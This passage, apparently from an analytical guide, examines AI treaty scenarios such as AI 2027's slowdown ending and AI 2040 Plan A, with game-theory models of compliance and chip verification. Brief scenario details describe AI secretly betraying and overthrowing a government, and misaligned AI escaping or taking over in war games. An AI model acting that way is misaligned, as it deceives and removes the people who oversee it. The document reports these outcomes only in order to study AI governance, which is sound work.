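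A reader can check whether a scenario gives a reason for each government decision its treaty depends on. If the story goes from "talks begin" to "the two presidents sign" with nothing in between, the writer has assumed the signing, even if the story then describes chips and inspectors in detail. The writer has also assumed that the treaty would survive a change of leader if the story never includes one.

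### Scenario sets that ask "what if"

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five stories that officials can use to develop and test policies. The stories combine uncertainties such as how quickly AI improves and how concentrated its development becomes. They leave out any policy response by the UK government, because a story in which British policy had already succeeded or failed would be useless for testing that policy. This omission is a stipulation, not a forecast that ministers will do nothing.

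The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has a similar purpose. The Centre did not choose its five main scenarios for plausibility alone. It places them on two axes, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, but warns that it has not defined these axes precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate.

Neither axis measures cooperation between states, which the Centre covers with a yes-or-no question about a binding framework. A "yes" adds a treaty to the scenario without explaining why anyone signed it, so all four premises are stipulated. An individual story can still add its own reasons, which readers should grade separately.

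The Centre for Future Generations gathered structured feedback on its scenarios from an independent group of experts and exchanged ideas with other scenario projects. Reviewers can catch inconsistencies and technical mistakes, but a consistent story can still contain a treaty that real governments would refuse.

The two axes affect how much a treaty would matter. In the Centre's Plateau scenario, AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls, and by 2027 the most important models are small, cheap and adapted to local languages. A state that secretly broke a compute cap would gain little, because extra compute no longer adds much capability. The treaty would be easy to keep but would achieve almost nothing, because data-centre inspections don't reach people who misuse small models. In a world with fast progress and only a few developers, inspectors would have fewer parties to watch,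 but each would be much more tempted to cheat. A writer who adds a treaty to a scenario set should check where the scenario lies on the axes before reusing another scenario's arguments about treaties.

### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 as a forecast with two endings. In one, the United States and China race to superintelligence and it wipes out humanity. In the other, the American government slows down the leading company, gives it the computing power of its competitors and has it rebuild its models so that people can follow their reasoning. In this slowdown ending, the United States and China conclude a treaty in the summer of 2028, when both already have AI far better than people at engineering and negotiation.

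In the story, AI advisers do much of the bargaining, and both governments accept the treaty because these superhuman negotiators find terms that suit both. The two countries also refit their factories to make tamper-evident chips that run only treaty-compliant AI. No company makes such chips today, and in the story advanced AI makes them possible. The story assumes that the negotiators succeed and that the chips can be made, although it describes the chips in some detail.

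The story barely tests whether the treaty would survive a new leader. The sitting vice president wins the American election in November 2028, so nobody hostile to the deal takes office. In China, the AI has secretly betrayed the government and helps to overthrow it around 2030, so the treaty never has to last as an agreement between two rivals.

This ending is of little use to a writer who wants a treaty *before* superintelligence, because the systems that such a treaty is meant to prevent do the hardest diplomatic and technical work in the story.

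### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what it thinks governments should do. The *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction, though one "plausible enough to aim for". According to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the document is 90 pages long, and its authors were still correcting it in late September.

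In this scenario, AI improves in 2027 and 2028 much as it does now, and it becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. The new president then has several options, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, described in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Under Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States uses up a few months of its lead on safety rules. Plan B adds an attempt to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage. Plan S shuts down AI development. The project also wrote short stories about these options. In the stories for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let China check American compliance.

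Under Plan A, the president offers China a deal in 2029. Both countries ban an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself faster than people can follow. Training of new models stops for about six months while engineers adapt existing data centres to run models for customers but not train large ones. Training then resumes in new data centres built to be monitored.

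Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how the two sides would account for their chips. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some writing to Plan A. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply of new ones. They would find most existing chips in data centres that use as much power as a power station produces, and trace others through the manufacturers' sales records. Each side would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could audit. The authors estimate that this would cover about 98.5% of existing chips.

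The deal also makes AI research public. Companies would publish their model designs, their training methods and the values they try to give their models, along with live records of activity in their research data centres, but would keep the trained models secret. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits from government auditors, because a company could do a lot between visits and might persuade a small team that a dangerous experiment was harmless. Rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to notice such an experiment.

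Each country regulates its own companies, watches what the others do, and complains if something alarms it. No world regulator runs the scheme. Over a year or two, most major countries join what the scenario calls the Consortium.

During the early 2030s, the United States and China raise the permitted level of AI capability together, which gives other companies and countries time to catch up. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these AI systems then work in heavily guarded data centres on how to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but its authors would let the pause continue until the safety problem was solved. Even with the slowdown, the economy is doubling every year by 2036 or 2037, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

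Countries keep building data centres under the deal, so they could reach superintelligence faster if it broke down. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but might need only a month by 2033, because it has so much more compute. The proposed remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*, under which each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing. If the deal broke down, this is meant to return both sides roughly to where they were before it.

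They suggest two ways to do this. Designers could make chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Or each country could build its new data centres near its rival, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In a crisis, the rival could seize these sites without bombing the other's home territory. The owners would probably wreck their own chips first, which would also put them out of use. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods, since some politicians will distrust a technical switch and others will refuse to put their data centres abroad.

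Anyone who destroys the other side's compute should expect to lose their own. The authors intend this loss to be severe enough that no government would accept it over a tariff, but one might accept it to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

### Institution or deterrent?

Plan A gives each government information about the other and keeps officials in constant contact, features that a liberal institutionalist would recognise. Kokotajlo compares it to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their staffs planned together every day while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Yet the deal ultimately rests on a threat, as a realist would expect. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it, at its most basic, "an arms control deal".

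Comparing the agreement with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, helps show what the agreement adds. MAIM needs no treaty. If one state bids aggressively for dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by quietly corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang model MAIM on nuclear deterrence and believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

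Under MAIM, each state has to rely on its spies to judge how close a rival is to dominance, and it may have to strike the rival's territory. Plan A replaces the spies' guesses with shared records and gives each side a way to respond that is less likely to start a war. It also lets the two countries set a common pace in ordinary years, when nobody is trying to gain dominance.

Keohane cautions that reputation cannot restrain a state that acts in secret or is beyond retaliation, which helps explain Plan A's design. Plan A tries to rule out both conditions by making research public and ensuring that each side can still hurt the other. It is best described as an institution that makes deterrence work. Whether either government would act on the threat is a separate question about how long the agreement would last.

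A scenario writer can test whether a branch depends on an agreement by imagining the branch without one. Deterrence under MAIM would remain, since the parties never agreed to anything. Plan A would lose its records, its inspectors and its shared ceiling on capability.

### Grading Plan A

The scenario gives reasons for both countries to sign. It argues that China, which has less compute than the United States, will want a deal once it realises that it can't catch up. In the scenario's words, "The more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind". Kokotajlo offers three reasons for the United States to sign. Companies might lose control of their AI, a president or chief executive who controlled superintelligence could become a dictator, and other nuclear powers might go to war before they lost everything. These are arguments for repeated interaction, because they describe a race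 that both sides could lose. The deal strengthens these arguments over time, since each year of growth makes a breakdown more damaging.

The two countries' reasons for a deal partly conflict, however. In a reply to a critic, one of the scenario's authors observed that the side that is behind generally has more reason to want a deal. A treaty needs both countries to sign, but if China falls further behind, Beijing becomes keener while Washington has more to give up. If China catches up, the reverse happens. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal.

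Issue linkage could close this gap, but the authors support it less than any other part of their argument. Kokotajlo says that his team has no strong opinion about the "horse trading" between Washington and Beijing. He admits that "we sort of handwave over exactly how the negotiations go" with the other countries that join the Consortium. The authors explain that a country like Mongolia might agree to host data centres because it could ask for money, part-ownership and a say in how AI develops. They simply assume that Washington and Beijing reach a bargain.

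The authors put the most work into verifiability. They wrote a side story about a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station and calculated how much electricity it would need, how it could obtain smuggled chips and how fast its AI would improve. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and assesses the chance that it could match top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. The authors call these best guesses, but the premise still counts as modelled because readers can see and dispute the inputs that determine whether the monitoring would work.

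Astral Codex Ten relies on past treaties to judge how long an agreement would last. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that the two countries should finish what they want to do within a decade or two, before the deal collapses. Unusually, Plan A assumes that the agreement will eventually fail and needs it to last only about a decade.

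The authors' war games provide a little evidence about how a change of leader could affect a deal. In roughly ten of about 100 games, the players began with an informal agreement between the United States and China on something like Plan A. These games went better on average than the others. In roughly two of them, though, the countries limited compute without making research public and learned little about safety. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Ten games are too few to estimate a rate, and the players are not heads of government, but the authors take seriously the possibility that a deal could end this way. Kokotajlo also describes a future president who favours AI, believes that superintelligence has become safe, and goes ahead because other countries are too unsure to destroy their own economies to stop it.

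| | Repeated interaction | Verifiability | Issue linkage | Regime stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 2027, slowdown ending** | Not used. Special chips enforce the treaty, so it doesn't depend on fear of later retaliation. | Stipulated. Advanced AI makes the necessary chips possible. | Stipulated. AI advisers find terms that both sides accept. | Stipulated. No hostile American leader takes office, and China's government later falls. |
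| **AI 2040: Plan A** | Argued. Both sides could lose a race, and leaving the deal costs more each year. | Modelled. The authors calculate what a secret project could achieve. | Stipulated between the United States and China; argued for countries that host data centres. | Supported by analogy with past arms treaties, with some evidence from war games. |
| **Centre for Future Generations, treaty question** | Stipulated | Stipulated | Stipulated | Stipulated |

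### A deal without a procedure for disputes

One scene in Plan A shows how the deal would work in practice. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Other companies notice quickly because the research is public. The discovery could be very profitable, but regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and those studies would be useless if the model gained new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators are happy to let the work continue, while American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other before Xi agrees "to ban this type of thing if the US does too."

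*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A is only half a deal. The scenario explains how countries would watch each other and how they could destroy each other's compute, but it has no rules for settling a disagreement before that point. The critic contrasts it with the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, which is meant to reach results that differ from what raw power would produce. In Plan A, the critic argues, the country that can threaten more effectively gets its way. The critic also doubts that this gap could be filled easily, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would give a third country the deciding vote.

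The scenario's author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and had deliberately kept it loose. The team would welcome a better system, but until then it considers public research and mutual destruction of compute, with governments handling disputes case by case, much better than no deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he hopes the arguments will eventually develop into a formal process in which experts make most of the judgements.

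The critic answered that the missing rules would also make governments less likely to sign. A leader who signs accepts a definite risk, that a rival could cripple the national economy, in return for protection from a less certain one. China might want to trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and an unstable leader might trigger it for reasons unrelated to AI. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but no instrument shows that AI research has become dangerous, and experts would disagree about it.

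The reply to the critic is a good answer to the question of whether a loose deal would be better than none. It doesn't explain why a cautious government would accept the risk, which is what the critic was asking by the end. The critic has the stronger case on the signing.

Rules might add less than the critic hopes, though. Between two great powers, a formal procedure cannot force the loser to comply, and under the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty there might never be a ruling. But a procedure can set out what counts as evidence, who hears a complaint first, and how long the other side must wait before it acts. Such rules make it less likely that a misunderstanding ends in the destruction of two economies, and neither country has to give up its veto to adopt them. Adding them to a branch also gives each leader a better reason to sign.

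### Stipulating the politics

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Friedman objects more broadly that Plan A is a design exercise, and that a scenario written to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. He thinks the authors confuse a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. The United States and China may both fear a catastrophe and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who gains most after the slowdown.

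Friedman argues that Beijing would like the terms of the deal because they give Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up. Washington would probably reject them for the same reasons. If the terms instead protected the American lead, China would see the treaty as a way to contain it. Better inspection wouldn't help, because inspectors can report whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to comply.

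He also thinks the scenario gives each country the other's strengths. The American president directs private companies and reorganises their data centres as if Congress, the courts and the states hardly mattered, while China becomes as open to auditors as a country with independent institutions. He disputes the assumption that Chinese leaders will agree once they understand the danger, because they might still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

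The authors and their allies say some of this themselves. Alexander writes that in the scenario America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. This makes the scenario harder to grade, because the same event can combine assumed behavior by America with believable behavior by other countries. Kokotajlo also accepts that readers have trouble telling the recommendations from the predictions. His rule is that everything is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted the main recommendations. For example, foreigners in the scenario receive a smaller share of the wealth from AI than Americans do. The authors predict this but would prefer equal shares in the long run.

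Kokotajlo's main defence is that what is politically possible can change quickly. He points out that the Trump administration, after long opposing AI regulation, issued an order that stopped the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models over fears that users could get around its safeguards. He adds that an alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union was politically impossible until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. In the war games that start without a deal, players representing the two countries have often agreed to shut AI down.

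These examples show that governments can change their minds, but they are better evidence for a treaty that follows a disaster than for the one in Plan A, which two presidents sign in 2029 to prevent a disaster. In the order against Claude, a government acted against a company in its own country, so it needed no bargain with a rival. The wartime alliance followed an invasion. In the war games, the agreements usually came after an AI had escaped or turned on people, and Kokotajlo says that by then it was usually too late.

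Whether the stipulation is a fault depends on what the authors use it to claim. They claim that if the two countries signed, the world would be safer than under the alternatives, and for this claim they are right to assume the signing. Kokotajlo, who has discussed this way of testing a policy with Lawfare, calls it "scenario scrutiny". The ten or so war games that begin with an agreement test policies in the same way.

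The authors also claim that the deal is plausible enough to aim for. They can't support this claim by assuming the deal is signed, because the plausibility of the signing is what's in doubt. They put the chance of anything like Plan A at about one in five at most, but the reader still needs to know what that estimate is based on.

One way to test a scenario is to reverse its assumption and check whether its conclusion still holds. If the British government does intervene, officials can still use its scenarios to compare results with and without the new policy. If the United States and China refuse to sign, Plan A can still be the best available plan for two countries that want a deal, but its account of chips, audits and growth would not show that the deal was achievable.

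Kokotajlo now wishes that the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had criticised the original for assuming that America would regulate only as part of a deal with China. In that version, the American government would already have accepted the drawbacks of its policy, so its offer would look more sincere, and some of the safety benefits would arrive even if the talks failed. Friedman similarly recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Each step would let the writer explain why the governments took the next one.

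## Testing the premise of repeated interaction

In Plan A, each government keeps the agreement because it expects to lose more later than it could gain by cheating now. That calculation depends on how much a government cares about later years, how much it would gain by cheating, and whether cheating could end the rivalry. The prisoners' dilemma is enough to roughly quantify all three.

### How much the future has to matter

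Suppose A and B play the compute-cap game every year, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each honours the cap until the other cheats, then cheats every year after. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*, and no threat available in the game is harsher.

Each government also values a point next year at only δ points today, where δ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. It combines the government's patience with the chance that the game will continue. A government that values next year at 95% of this year and sees a 90% chance that the rivalry will continue on the same terms has a δ of about 0.86.

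If both honour the cap, A gets 3 every year, a stream worth 3/(1 − δ) today. If A cheats, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Honouring the cap is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For any payoffs, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a cheat gains at first, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the punishment begins. If the threatened punishment is milder, sustaining cooperation requires more patience. Against tit for tat, a cheat can alternate between cheating and making amends, collecting 5 and 0 in turn, and this is better than steady cooperation until δ reaches about 0.67.

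Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat every year, cheating remains its best reply however patient it is. In Gan's model of an AI pause, mutual racing likewise stays stable even when a pause could work.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon drops the yearly rounds and lets a state cheat at any moment. Its rival can respond only after a delay, which he calls the detection lag. His condition is the same as the one above, but with δ measured over the lag, so a "round" is the time that cheating goes unanswered. At a discount rate of 10% a year and a threshold of 0.5, the condition would hold for lags of up to almost seven years.

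Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce than even ones, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break the agreement. If a pause gave the leading country 2.5 a year and the follower 3.5, the leader's threshold would rise to 0.63 and the follower's would fall to 0.38. The pause would hold only if both countries met their thresholds, so the leader's higher threshold would make it harder to sustain.

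### When cheating can end the game

A tolerance of seven years looks generous because the victim can still punish the cheat after that time. Fearon notes an exception in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state may permanently weaken its opponents, so they can't retaliate. A decisive advantage in AI would do the same to a rival country.

To illustrate, suppose A cheats and has a probability *q* of winning a decisive advantage before B can respond. If it succeeds, it gets 5 in every later year. If it fails, B punishes it and both get 1. A's expected payoff in each later year is 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, and the condition for honouring the cap becomes

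3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4*q*)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that cheating wins a decisive advantage (*q*) | Lowest discount factor that sustains the treaty | Longest lag it tolerates at a discount rate of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.9 years |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 4.1 years |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.8 years |
| 0.50 or more | Unattainable | None |

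At *q* = 0.5 the discount factor would have to be 1 or more, so no real government is patient enough. These numbers are only an illustration, because the payoffs are a convention, nobody can measure *q*, and the calculation ignores the open race after a failed attempt, which either side might win. The table also holds *q* fixed while the lag varies, although a longer lag would give the cheat more time to succeed. But any set of prisoners' dilemma payoffs has a cut-off at *q* = (R − P)/(T − P), above which the threat of retaliation cannot hold the treaty together.

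Both governments have to believe that their own chances are below the cut-off. A president whose advisers are overconfident may cheat on a treaty that a better-informed president would have kept.

### A motive that works against the treaty

Scenario writers often explain a treaty by saying that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. This is a good reason to want a treaty, but it also implies that cheating could bring an enormous and permanent advantage. Repeated interaction would then do less to keep the parties honest after they sign.

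Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might achieve a "strategic monopoly" on power. They rely on the threat of sabotage to prevent this, because they don't expect a state to give up that much power for the sake of good relations ten years later. A writer who accepts their premise and still wants a treaty to last needs something that makes cheating less likely to succeed or makes success less attractive.

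One reply is that the race may not be decisive. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still be exposed to its nuclear missiles. The loser would be in a bad position but could still retaliate, so the repeated game would continue. To gain a monopoly, the winner would also have to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired. A writer can defend a low *q* by explaining why AI would not make this possible in time. However, the less decisive the race is, the less urgent the treaty becomes, and the writer may need another reason for two rivals to sign it.

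A shared catastrophe is a better reason, because it reduces the value of winning. If the winner's own AI has a 40% chance of escaping control and leaving everyone with nothing, the expected prize falls from 5 to 3 a year. At *q* = 0.5, where no discount factor was high enough to sustain the treaty before, it now holds if δ is at least 0.67.

The claim "we will all die if anyone builds it" therefore supports a treaty much better than the claim "they will rule us if they build it first". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues rests mainly on the first claim, while Plan A mixes the two. Kokotajlo's worries about loss of control and nuclear war make winning less attractive. His worry that a president could become a dictator supports a treaty less clearly, because it gives citizens a reason to want one, but that president would also decide whether to cheat.

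### The stag hunt

If the risk is high enough, the game becomes a stag hunt instead of a prisoners' dilemma. In Rousseau's story, hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. No hunter gains by leaving if the others stay, but one who expects the others to leave should chase a hare too.

The compute cap becomes a stag hunt when fear of catastrophe cuts T from 5 to 2, as in the earlier example. A then does best to comply, even without the threat of later punishment, if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. That threshold rises with the harm of being cheated. If being cheated meant subjugation, with a payoff of −3 instead of 0, A would have to be at least 80% sure that B would comply.

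Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, estimate when two states would be in this position. In their model, each state either races, accepting a 15% risk that a system it builds escapes control, or pauses to make development as safe as possible. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and assume that the cost of catastrophe, C, is higher. If C is low, both states race. If it is very high, each pauses whatever the other does. At values in between, the game is a stag hunt, which they call the Trust world, where both would rather pause together than race together but neither wants to pause alone. When one country is well ahead, a fourth outcome can also occur, in which the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it.

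The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. In the first case, for example, a mutual pause is stable only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

| Case | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which each state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, 15% risk, small differences in capability matter a great deal | 1.6 | 8.9 |
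| Loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty about who would win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk of 5% instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The results support the two replies above. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller, the risk is higher, or it is unclear who would win. The wide gap between the columns also matters, because a pause depends on trust anywhere within it.

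The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More importantly, each state in the model chooses only once, so it cannot punish cheating in a later round. The model also assumes that someone wins the race safely even when both states pause, which resembles a careful race more than a treaty that stops development for decades.

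The argument that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is based on open letters, opinion polls, the safety institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked. None of this evidence measures how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh a catastrophe against a victory, and the result depends on that comparison.

Companies may face the same problem. In the model from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the others will quit first.

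Trust may not be enough if cheating becomes easy and undetectable. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario imagined that both governments had an algorithm so efficient that either could run superintelligence in secret. The deal would then hold only if each government feared its own system too much to switch it on, even knowing the other might. This case corresponds to the right-hand column of the table, and it requires much more of leaders than agreeing to a verified pause.

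### What models of technology races find

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how dangerous a race becomes without an agreement. In the model, two states differ in capability, and each decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the less it sacrificed, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states equally.

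The danger of the race depends especially on *decisiveness*, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, and *enmity*, which is how much a state minds its rival winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because states gain more by cutting corners. States also choose less safety when enmity is higher. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which uses a second model, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

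High decisiveness therefore makes a race more dangerous and a secret effort more likely to succeed, so retaliation often protects a treaty least where the treaty would do the most good. However, as the average damage from a disaster rises, states invest the same amount or more in safety, which fits the argument that a shared catastrophe encourages restraint.

Better information can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation of two very hostile states, openness was safer than secrecy at low and moderate decisiveness but more dangerous at high decisiveness.

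They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted of mass-produced missiles, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. They illustrate the danger of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. Physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission while nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. Once American and British officials became confident that a bomb was feasible, funding rose sharply, and the United States went ahead with the first test although some of its scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

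The model's makers chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the model can describe past races but don't test it. The makers also leave agreements to future work, so the finding about openness applies most directly to a race that follows a treaty's collapse. Two countries that had shared their research for years would know how close the race was, and if the race was decisive, that knowledge could make it more reckless.

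### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Before states can keep an agreement, they have to choose it from many possible versions, and Fearon argues that this choice is harder when states give more weight to future payoffs.

His model has two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. When states care a great deal about the future, getting the preferred deal is worth more, because its advantages last, and waiting another month matters relatively little. Both therefore bargain harder, and agreement takes longer.

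In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest case, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. With a discount rate of 2%, his formula gives an average wait of five years. The patience that would make governments better at keeping a treaty would also make them slower to sign it.

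Fearon finds this pattern in the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Dulles considered the arms race costly but expected the other side to give in first. A president who believes that China will run short of chips could reason the same way. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, by contrast, the decisive concessions came in 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. A branch in which talks succeed quickly is easier to believe if it includes a deadline that neither side can move.

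Fearon's result about delay is less secure than the condition for enforcement. It comes from a model with only two possible deals. If states can agree on a compromise between the two deals and know each other's limits, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Delay can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, which describes Washington and Beijing fairly well. Fearon presents his historical evidence as preliminary.

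A short agreement is easier to negotiate, but if both governments know the last day of the pause, neither has a reason to comply on that day. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to comply the day before, and so on back to the first day. Fearon points out that this effect can disappear if the parties don't know exactly when the last round will be. A pause that ends when experts judge superintelligence to be safe, as Plan A would allow, is therefore more stable than one that expires in 2040.

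In Fearon's model, states that expect any agreement to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, and may negotiate only for show. If diplomats in the early chapters of a scenario argue for months over detailed terms, they probably believe the deal can be enforced, and the writer should give them a reason to believe it.

### Relative gains

Realists also object that states worry about relative gains, as Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) before Mearsheimer did. A simple way to represent this worry is to subtract *k* times the rival's lead from a state's payoff, or add *k* times the state's own lead if it is ahead.

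With *k* = 1, cheating on a compliant rival is worth 10 instead of 5, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If a pause gives the leader 2.5 and the follower 3.5, a leader with *k* = 2 values the deal at 0.5. It values an open race at 1, so it won't sign, even though the pause would raise its own payoff from 1 to 2.5.

Two articles published in 1991 narrowed the objection. Robert Powell argued that states worry about relative gains when a rival could use those gains to attack without unacceptable losses, not because such worries are a fixed part of how states think. Duncan Snidal showed that the problem is most severe between two states and weakens as more take part, since a loss to one partner matters less among many. These arguments are much less reassuring about the United States and China bargaining over a technology with obvious military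 uses than about trade among a dozen allies.

Fearon describes concern about relative gains as a commitment problem. The concern blocks a deal only if the state that gains more cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength later, and the parties cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. He thinks Grieco's own cases, in trade between the United States and Europe, offer little evidence that anyone feared military threats or economic extortion.

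For AI the first condition is easy to meet, so the outcome depends on the second. A shared ceiling on capability, like the one in Plan A, looks fair but lets followers catch up, so it doesn't preserve the existing balance. A similar branch therefore has to include either a reason the leader has stopped valuing its lead or something the leader receives in exchange for it.

### Questions to put to a branch

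- What does a government win if it cheats successfully, and for how long? If the answer is permanent dominance, the writer can't rely on the threat of later retaliation.
- How likely does each government think it is to succeed? An official who is eager to cheat will give a higher number than a neutral expert would, and leaders may listen to that official.
- Would the winner suffer in a catastrophe too, and do the leaders in the story believe it? A warning that persuades only scientists doesn't change a government's payoffs.
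- If the game is a stag hunt, what has each government seen the other do that justifies its trust?
- When the victim discovers the violation, what can it still do to the cheat?
- Which government gets the worse terms, and why did it stop holding out for better ones?
- Does the balance of power shift while both sides comply? If it does, the losing side may be more tempted to cheat in the fifth year than it was in the first.
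- Do the parties know the date on which the agreement ends? If they do, the writer needs a reason for compliance in the final months.

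## Testing the premise that compliance can be verified

Retaliation deters cheating only if the victim learns of the cheating in time to act. When the American government assessed verification for the START treaty in 1989, it separated three tasks, and Gan applies the same distinction to AI. To verify compliance, a government has to collect information to detect cheating, judge whether the cheating is strategically significant, and have countermeasures ready in time.

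A scenario in which inspectors find a hidden data centre covers only detection. Suppose the complying state has nine months to respond before the cheating state's lead becomes too large. Its analysts take five months to notice the site, and its intelligence agencies spend three more arguing over whether it is a secret AI project or a badly labelled cloud facility. The government then needs two months to restart its own training. Each step seems reasonable, but together they take ten months, so the response comes a month too late.

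Verification also covers several different claims. Those in a United Nations (2025) brief on frontier AI include claims about a developer's computing power, the properties of a training run, the safety tests applied and the uses of the finished model. Some of these are much easier to check than others, so a branch should specify which claim its inspectors check.

### What inspectors can observe

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups. A state can use *national technical means*, such as satellites, without anyone's permission. *Access-dependent methods* require the other state to admit inspectors, and *hardware-dependent methods* require an agreement about the chips. If a state refuses all cooperation, its rivals can use only national technical means.

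Chips and large data centres are the easiest things to observe. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, and chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity that the treaty restricts. Inspectors would use declarations, visits and factory records to locate the chips, then monitor them. If governments let them in, inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. Future chips could report their own location by timing their exchanges with servers around the world, but they would need better protection against tampering.

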